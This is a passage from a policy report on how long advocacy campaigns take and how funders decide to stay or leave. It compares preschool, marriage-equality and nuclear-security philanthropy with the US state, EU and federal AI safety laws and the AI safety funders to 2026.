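Some of the old objections have also come back. According to the National Education Policy Center, a report by Fuller, the critic of Proposition 82, described childcare centres closing and found that four-year-olds from middle-class and affluent families were more likely to benefit from transitional kindergarten. Childcare providers had warned in 2006 that losing older children would leave them unable to afford the care of babies. Advocates won in 2021 by going through the legislature, but the economics of childcare had not changed. A funder who stopped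 when the governor signed the bill would have missed the problem the campaign had left unsolved.

Fast wins can be fragile too. *Climbing the Mountain* (Gill and Freedman, 2014) describes a project by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, funded by the Gates Foundation, to renew US support for farming in poor countries. It started in September 2008, in time to give the incoming Obama administration a ready plan. By the following July, President Obama and other leaders had promised at a summit to reduce global hunger, and the US programme that followed, Feed the Future, was worth $3.5 billion. Gill and Freedman, who advise foundations on advocacy, noted that defending the gains might require lasting investment. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had led the programme. Advocacy grants might not have saved it, but the campaign had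 won in ten months without having to build much support among voters or in Congress.

### Comparing the decisions

The reasons for staying and leaving overlap more than the results suggest:

| Decision | Setback | Apparent reasons | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packard stays with preschool, 2006 | 61% of voters reject Proposition 82 | Ten-year commitment with about seven years left | Small new grade for four-year-olds in 2010 |
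| Packard extends to 2023 with a new aim | Original goal unmet in 2013 | Access had improved but quality lagged | Preschool law for all four-year-olds in 2021 |
| Marriage funders stay, 2004–05 and 2008 | State bans and Proposition 8 | Shared plan that allowed for losses, then a new message | Nationwide win in 2015 |
| MacArthur leaves nuclear security, 2020 | Goals for 2025 and 2030 out of reach | Lack of progress, a temporary programme and perhaps new leadership | Acute difficulties for grantees |

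Packard and MacArthur both set long deadlines and hired outside evaluators, yet they made opposite decisions, partly because they asked their evaluators to do different things. Packard's evaluators looked at the programme's momentum and likelihood of success, and tried to help the staff improve it. MacArthur's evaluators assessed a strategy against goals with deadlines.

If Packard had used MacArthur's test in 2009, it would have asked whether it could see a way to preschool for all three- and four-year-olds by 2013. Voters were opposed and the state was short of money, so the answer would have been no, and Packard might have left a year before the law that created transitional kindergarten. But Packard's test could have kept MacArthur in nuclear security indefinitely, because a field full of respected experts can show momentum for decades without changing any government's policy.

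Gill and Freedman think policy efforts are often given the wrong time horizon. They warn against treating a ten-year effort like a short campaign, and against building long-term institutions when there is an immediate chance to win. The preschool deadline was at least eight years too early. The nuclear deadlines may have been unrealistic from the start. If so, missing them is better evidence of poor planning than of poor work by the grantees.

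In hindsight, Packard and the marriage funders look right to have stayed. But each of them made only one of the two possible choices, so nobody can observe how the campaign would have gone without them. A later win is weaker evidence for the grants than it seems. Suppose that a campaign had a 25% chance of winning within 15 years without a foundation's money and a 30% chance with it. If it wins, the probability that the money made the difference is

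(30 − 25) ÷ 30 ≈ 17%,

assuming that the money never turned a win into a loss. If the chance without the money had been only 10%, the same win would owe something to the foundation with a probability of 67%. The win itself looks identical in both cases. The difference lies in an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is exactly what a history of the winning campaign cannot supply.

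Such histories also tend to make the path look straighter than it was. Soskis points out that it is fairly easy to start from a final success and work backwards to the events that seem to have caused it. Donors to the marriage campaign were also partly responsible for its false starts and failures, though the best-known accounts focus more on what worked.

Unfinished campaigns are rarely cited as examples of a funder's patience or stubbornness. Packard has also supported work on national paid family leave. The House passed its first such bill, for four weeks of leave, but it never became law. If Congress adopts paid leave in 2035, somebody may describe Packard's support as far-sighted, but few people will write about the grants if it never does. The three main cases here are documented partly because two of the campaigns won and because MacArthur, a very large donor, chose to explain itself.

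A donor's share of a field's funding also matters when judging its exit. When a foundation that supplies 2% of the money leaves, other donors may fill the gap, and the advocates can usually carry on. MacArthur supplied close to half, so its exit changed the prospects of the whole field, including grantees whose work other donors still valued. It could not simply reverse the decision when the war in Ukraine began, because some experts would already have taken other jobs, and new grants could not quickly have replaced their long-standing relationships with officials.

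## How long AI safety laws have taken so far

California passed the first US state law on catastrophic risks from AI about twenty months after a legislator introduced the first bill. New York took nine months and Illinois seventeen. Nine of the ten reforms timed earlier in this report took longer than California's law. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, and the proposals that would stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous system have failed or are still pending.

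The times in the table follow the same rules as those for the other reforms, running from the first bill or formal proposal to signature. For the EU, a cycle is one five-year parliamentary term. The figures run to early December 2026.

| Policy | First proposal | Defeats | Adoption | Takes effect | Months | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California frontier AI law | February 2024 | Veto, September 2024 | September 2025, in a weaker form | January 2026 | 20 | 2 |
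| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | None | December 2025, in a weaker form | January 2027 | 9 | 1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | February 2025, as another bill | None recorded | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | 17 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | None | June 2024 | In stages, 2025 to 2028 | 38 | 1 |
| Federal duties on frontier developers | December 2024 | One lapse | Not adopted | – | 24 so far | 2 |
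| Federal preemption of state AI laws | May 2025 | Dropped from two large bills | Not adopted | – | 19 so far | 1 |
| Federal ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | None yet | Not adopted | – | 3 so far | 1 |

"Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The starting dates are debatable. For example, California's campaign would be two years long if counted from September 2023, when state senator Scott Wiener filed a short outline bill.

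### California: what the second bill left out

Wiener's SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out most of the differences between the two bills. The table's rows on releases and fines come from the bills themselves.

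| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Kept |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Compulsory every year | Dropped; developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
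| Computing providers | Must check who their customers are | Dropped |
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some expensive modified versions | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
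| Harm that counts | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or similarly grave harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control over a model | Not a separate category | Added |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Kept for a narrower group of staff |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

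In the veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53 did not fix this, because the final law also depends on a developer's size. Legislators even removed a clause from an early draft that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. The bigger difference from SB 1047 was that SB 53 required much less of companies. A funder who took the veto message at face value might have funded a campaign for a bill covering more models, which would probably have met even more resistance.

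Newsom also commissioned an expert report after the veto. It came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July and removed it before the final vote.

The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure, and a company can meet them without disclosing much. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The law may also apply to few companies. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, made by xAI and OpenAI, though these estimates are uncertain because developers publish little about training.

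SB 53 is a partial win measured against SB 1047. It kept the earlier bill's provisions on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but none of the clauses that could have prevented a model's release.

### New York and Illinois copied and changed the text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it in early 2026, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

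The initial bill also included compulsory third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version dropped both and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than California's, and gives some rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

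Two state legislatures passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and both times the governor kept it from becoming law. Campaigners for binding limits in these states had enough votes in the legislature, but they still needed to persuade the governor or get a different one.

Illinois went further than either state on audits. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier Illinois bill on the subject, H.B. 3506, was introduced in the same two-year legislature.

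Bullock doubts the audits will work well. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to cause the least trouble. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define them. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, which California and New York rejected. Whether the audits are effective will depend on standards that no one has written yet.

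### The EU passed its law and then postponed part of it

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council of national ministers were still working on the bill, so they could add such rules without starting again. The Act became law in June 2024.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply from 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can designate smaller models. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, a power that is the closest any of these laws comes to a binding limit. But EU negotiators never seriously considered requiring a shutdown capability or placing duties on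 computing providers. SB 1047 included both, and CSIS reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

The Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, and that ban began to apply in December 2026.

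Lawmakers took 38 months to pass the law and about eight months to pass the delay to its high-risk duties. If those duties aren't postponed again, companies will have to meet them between six and a half and seven and a half years after the law was first proposed.

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills have mostly followed the usual pattern of lapsing and starting again.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Progress |
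| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Give the government's AI testing institute a basis in law | Senate committee approved it; lapsed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | Create a federal office to review the riskiest models | Lapsed within weeks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Protect staff who report serious dangers | Not enacted |
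| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Require federal testing before deployment | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Not enacted |

The first of these has continued to influence legislation the longest. A draft released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, incorporated it along with other bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Many stalled proposals become law as part of a larger bill, but this larger bill stalled too.

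Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the precursor clause is broad enough to cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

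All unfinished bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. The superintelligence ban will then have failed in one Congress, after less than four months of consideration. That failure will be very weak evidence about its chances, which were low from the start because the proposal is so ambitious. Better evidence will be who sponsors it next time and whether the narrower version attracts any Republicans.

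### Preemption has failed repeatedly as well

AI companies and investors have run their own campaign for a national law to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders dropped it in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the proposal "controversial", and cites a Forbes estimate that put the lobbying fight over state laws at $150 million.

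President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order that month. He set up a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with "onerous" AI laws. By the following June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a preemption law again. Legislators in states with strict AI laws objected, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) notes that the plan put the federal government in conflict with Republican states as well as Democratic ones.

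So a campaign with the president's support, plenty of money and two must-pass bills it could be attached to has not won in nineteen months. Its opponents included child safety groups, unions and conservative populists as well as AI safety groups. Safety advocates have benefited from the same obstacles in Congress that hold up their own bills.

### The deal of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create federal safety rules for frontier developers in exchange for blocking state laws on AI development for three years. The draft came out within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote and a White House order on AI security (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

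On the federal side of the trade, developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as in California. Licensed outside auditors would regularly check whether the developers' precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would get $100 million a year and the power to write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on what audits must cover at a minimum.

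In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but their laws on the use of AI would remain in force. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

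*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour. Prominent safety groups also rejected it. According to *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on AI safety money in politics, one of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings without mentioning the draft's safety rules.

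#### The case for taking it

State laws can't do everything the draft would have done. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it, and it can't build a competent regulator in months. A weak federal agency that has legal powers and a budget could be strengthened after the next scare. Federal rules could also stop a developer from using a document that has no substance to comply, or from hiring a lenient auditor.

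Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks it was probably never going to pass. He is more concerned about what other legislators learned from the attacks on Trahan. A member who cares about AI risk but disagrees with the safety groups on other issues may now expect attack ads for proposing a compromise. Any federal law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so advocates need to avoid scaring off many potential sponsors.

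#### The case for refusing it

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he concludes that as written it would do more harm than good, mainly because of how much state law it would preempt. Courts have often considered a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from giving. On that reasoning, the draft would override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules on chatbots for children that companies can meet only by changing how they train a model.

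The states would also lose the laws they might have passed from 2027 to 2029. These could be more ambitious than the present ones, because the risks will be harder to ignore as models improve. Congress could renew the three-year ban. The 2026 rules might also last a long time, because Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws.

The draft's safety rules also had gaps. They did not clearly specify what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. They protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both.

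#### Was waiting a good bet?

Leicht describes the safety groups' decision as a bet that waiting will help them, because public concern will grow and the terms will improve. The first few months support the prediction about terms. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. This is much closer than the draft to the narrow exchange Bullock had asked for, in which federal frontier rules replace state frontier rules and little else. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Including the sponsor,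 three of the six members behind it were Republicans.

In September, Senators Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in court. It would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on aides and a lobbyist. The senators had not published any text. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess.

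The rejection may not have caused the improvement. Sponsors release discussion drafts to find out what people dislike, so polite criticism might have narrowed the preemption clause as effectively as attack advertisements. The better terms also have little value until Congress passes them, and it had not done so by early December.

A rough calculation shows how much the bet depends on the states. Suppose the June deal had been certain to pass, and that refusing it left a 15% chance of a better federal law in the next Congress, the top of the range for campaigns that have already failed twice. Looking only one Congress ahead, the later law would have to be worth

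1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

times as much as the deal to make waiting worthwhile for its own sake. Few amendments are that valuable. Refusal makes more sense if the state laws it protects are worth a lot, or if the deal had little chance of passing anyway. Both were plausible in June 2026. The case for refusing has become weaker since then, because the FRONTIER Act appears to take much less from the states.

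### Executive orders are faster but easier to undo

The quickest federal actions on AI safety came from the executive branch rather than Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The administration had opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said it was studying an order that would require future models to be "proven safe" before release.

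The order that followed in June was milder. It set up a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access to models before release, and the National Security Agency leads the testing of the models' hacking abilities. The government's AI testing centre, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models from the public. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The US therefore had a binding limit on the release of an AI model for nineteen days. The limit took effect about two months after the event that prompted it, under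 a law written for other purposes.

Advocates who want such limits might take some encouragement from this, but executive action is a poor substitute for a law. The company got no hearing, and nobody outside the government knew what standard the model had failed. A later president can also reverse an order in a day. President Biden's order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it in January 2025.

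But campaigners who count only legislation would have missed the most forceful US intervention of the year, which came through executive action. A campaign can prepare a proposal for officials as well as for Congress, as happened with the AIDS drug provision that President Clinton put into effect himself. In the AI case, though, a sudden demonstration of hacking ability seems to have influenced officials more than any group's proposal did.

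### Campaign spending in 2026

Political groups also began spending on elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include venture capital investors and OpenAI leaders, opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Public First, a network connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported candidates who took AI safety seriously.

Leading the Future and Public First fought most visibly over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, ran with Public First's support and lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht writes that even $19 million was not enough to elect a charismatic champion of AI safety. The result shows that neither side could easily win a seat by spending money. Leading the Future's money may not have been what beat Bores, since Lasher had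 been the presumptive nominee from the start.

The spending may have done some harm. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI, because any race that attracted AI money turned into a fight about AI. Baumgartner and colleagues also found in their federal lobbying study that well-funded sides tended to attract well-funded opponents. One primary isn't enough to confirm this for AI, but donors should expect open spending on a candidate to attract some opposing money.

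The elections may have changed who is blocking federal AI law. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that many members of the incoming Congress want stricter AI rules, but their bills will have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Londono welcomes this as a chance to pass a modest law. Supporters of binding limits face the same obstacle as supporters of family leave did in 1990, when a majority in Congress was not enough to overcome a veto.

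### Why disclosure rules passed first

The record so far looks like this, with the most demanding proposals at the bottom:

| Demand | Adopted | Removed, vetoed or pending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan and report incidents | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act pending |
| Hire outside auditors every year | Illinois | Vetoed and later removed in California, removed in New York |
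| Be able to shut a model down; check computing customers | None | Vetoed in California |
| Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | None | Vetoed in California, removed in New York |
| Do not build superintelligence | None | Pending in Congress |

The obvious explanation is that disclosure is easier to win. CSIS concluded the same from its own comparison, in which bills with heavy requirements failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. California is good evidence for this, because the senator, governor and party were the same both times and the biggest difference was the bill. In New York, the governor signed the disclosure rules but insisted on removing the ban on dangerous releases.

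But complying had also become easier for companies by then. In May 2024 leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so by 2025 California was partly making compulsory what they had already agreed to do. This helps explain why the laws passed so quickly, but it also means they may have changed companies' behaviour less than that speed suggests. Illinois fits this explanation less well, because it adopted an audit requirement that had failed in two other states.

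Democratic control of the legislature and governorship in all three states also helped, but it was not enough on its own. SB 1047 failed in California, and a similar disclosure bill in Massachusetts, another Democratic state, was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Texas, a Republican state, has also limited AI development. The law that Bullock mentions prohibits building systems for certain sexual and exploitative purposes. Few people defend those purposes, as with the targets of the Take It Down Act, so the law is a poor guide to how Texas would treat a limit on powerful general-purpose models.

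Unusual attention to AI safety only partly explains how fast these laws passed. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, when governments were talking less about AI safety and the White House was hostile to it. The Illinois legislature acted within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the timing may have helped the audit clause survive. In Washington, the same announcement led to an executive order, an export control and several proposals within a few months, but no act of Congress.

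Three state laws are a very small sample, and they aren't independent, because New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's text. CSIS compared frontier AI bills in five states. California's campaign ran for two cycles and the others for one each, counting the unfinished ones in Michigan and Massachusetts. Three wins in six cycles is a 50% win rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 88%. If the true rate were only 22%, the share of large state campaigns that the education network 50CAN won, three or more wins in six would still happen by chance about one time in eight. CSIS also did not choose its bills at random, so its comparison may leave out proposals that failed with little notice in other states.

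A funder could reasonably expect a disclosure bill in a friendly state to pass within two cycles, but should treat a federal one as an ordinary contested bill with unusually prominent sponsors. No US campaign has won binding limits on development, so there is no past win from which to estimate a rate. The closest attempts passed two legislatures before a governor stopped them, which means they failed later in the process than most bills do. A campaign for a federal limit would also have to get past the Senate and a president who has said he opposes robust regulation.

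## How AI safety funders have treated advocacy groups

The groups that campaigned for the state AI laws and the federal bills that haven't passed depend on a few donors. Most of those donors give far more to research than to advocacy, and they explain their decisions about advocacy in general terms. When they stopped supporting one lobbying group in 2025, its director published the donors' replies.

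### Who pays at the end of 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people who seek grants or want to donate, gives rough estimates of what each funder spends on AI safety. Here are the largest, with two smaller ones that matter to advocates:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $400 million | $1 billion |
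| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20 million |

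Some of the 2026 figures may be too high. The Longview figure is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because its staff would spend more time building new organisations that could absorb money later.

None of these totals separates lobbying from research. In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, the group that closed, went through the funders' public grant lists and found that less than 2% of the money went to groups that lobby directly. With unlisted grants included, the true share was probably between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field gave a best guess of 2.5%, which is $20 million a year if total spending was $800 million. The bulletin's figures for 2025 total only about $550 million, which would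 reduce that to $14 million.

One company, Anthropic, has since given more than either amount. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

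This money is a poor substitute for grants to lobbying groups. Public First Action passes some of it to super PACs, which spend it on elections. Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action doesn't have to because it is a social welfare organisation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which rules pass, so a group that wants the power to block Anthropic's releases can't count on the company's support. The same problem arises with the OpenAI Foundation.

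In October 2025 ten older foundations, including MacArthur and Packard, also announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. It covers subjects such as work, education and democracy, so only part of the money is likely to go to campaigns about catastrophic risk.

### What the funders say they look for

The most detailed public criteria are in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Staff considered six things:

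- whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk from AI
- the applicant's track record
- the applicant's judgement under uncertainty
- whether the applicant understood how the project could fail or do harm
- whether the budget was reasonable
- whether the project was the right size

Coefficient Giving typically offered first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could renew them once there was more evidence of success. Its staff weighed the criteria "holistically", without published scores, and did not plan to give feedback on most initial applications. The six subject areas included developing policy proposals and legal frameworks, but not lobbying for them. Advocacy groups could apply for general support, but the standard was higher than for single projects.

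The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants using numbers that come from individual judgements. For its 2025 round, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then specified how much to defer to each evaluator, and software turned these inputs into recommended grants, which he could adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that as going to AI.

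Four organisations that do a lot of advocacy received recommendations totalling about $3.3 million, or roughly a tenth of the round:

| Organisation | Six main evaluators | Three "freedom" evaluators | Total, including other evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $445,000 | $228,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $516,000 |
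| Secure AI Project | $33,000 | $331,000 | $383,000 |

The "freedom" evaluators were a separate panel asked to support uses of AI that protect individual liberty. The two panels recommended similar amounts in total, about $15 million and $14 million, but disagreed almost completely about Encode and the Secure AI Project. Both advocacy groups might have received very little if the evaluators had been chosen slightly differently.

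The fund's process is also slow for groups trying to pass a bill. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, applications for the 2026 round were due on 22 April, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September and pay by the end of the year. It makes smaller "speculation grants" in the meantime, usually within a month of approval. Nonprofit applicants must be charities or have a charity as sponsor, which seems to exclude social welfare organisations that apply without one.

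Longview names US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities its AI team supported in 2025. Much of that support isn't public because Longview shares reports on its private funds only with donors, which lets it back riskier or confidential projects. Its public fund is small by comparison and received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes grants of between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects. One fund manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average meets a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. The fund does not seem to have supported any group set up mainly to lobby.

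### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to pass binding safety law, and it registered as a social welfare organisation so it could lobby without limit. Much of the founding team left soon after the first professional hires that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, took over as executive director.

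In April 2024 the group published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would have required companies to hire outside auditors for their most advanced AI systems and allowed a new federal office to block a release if an audit was inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, security at large data centres and emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on federal rulemaking, in the hope of attracting Republicans.

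Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the bill soon. He thought advocates had missed a policy window in spring 2023, when warnings from AI experts alarmed Congress but the movement had neither a bill nor lobbyists to promote one. The plan was to have both ready for the next crisis. The Center for AI Policy told donors in its appeal for 2025 that this crisis "could be right around the corner".

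By May 2025 the group had held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices, and news outlets had quoted it 46 times. It had publicly supported about a dozen bills. It was the only organisation listed as a supporter of one of them, a $5 million plan to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Three congressional offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, such as strengthening a safety office or protecting the financial independence of that office's officials.

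The accepted changes are the most informative of these results, since a busy office is unlikely to rewrite a bill just to be polite. But none of the three bills passed, and Green-Lowe said that Washington norms prevented him from naming the offices, so outsiders can't check what changed or whether the offices would have made the changes anyway.

In 2024, several donors wrote the group six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising a year's salary for that person took one hour. The staff reached its full size of ten in January 2025, at a cost of at least $1.6 million a year, just as funding fell by more than half. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group earlier, but Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund all declined to. In May 2025 the group had about $150,000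 left, little more than a month's costs, and by June it had shut down.

### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

While the group was closing, Green-Lowe argued in a series of essays that its failure to raise money was part of a wider mistake. By his count, the US had three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because the main obstacle was no longer a lack of ideas. In his view, AI companies profit from releasing products early and bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Changing those incentives, he argued, takes political power, and Congress won't act on a research paper unless someone turns it into a bill and promotes it.

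The ratio is uncertain because the two kinds of work overlap. Researchers at think tanks such as RAND, for example, also brief officials. The former employee who examined the grant lists thought five to one was more realistic. But neither ratio shows what the next grant should pay for. If most new advocates would repeat what existing ones do, research could still be the better use of money, even if there are already three times as many researchers as advocates.

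Research on lobbying only partly supports Green-Lowe. Most proposals in Congress lack an organised campaign, which fits his claim that good ideas go unused. But the evidence that lobbying or money changes outcomes is weak, so it is hard to justify advocacy just because there is little of it.

Green-Lowe also complained about how funders choose which groups to support. For five years he had helped counties award grants for homelessness services, using a published scoring sheet. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. AI safety funders, he said, never told his group how many meetings, news articles or changes to bills they expected for about $2 million. He wanted them to publish weighted criteria, score each application and write down their reasons whenever they overruled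 the score.

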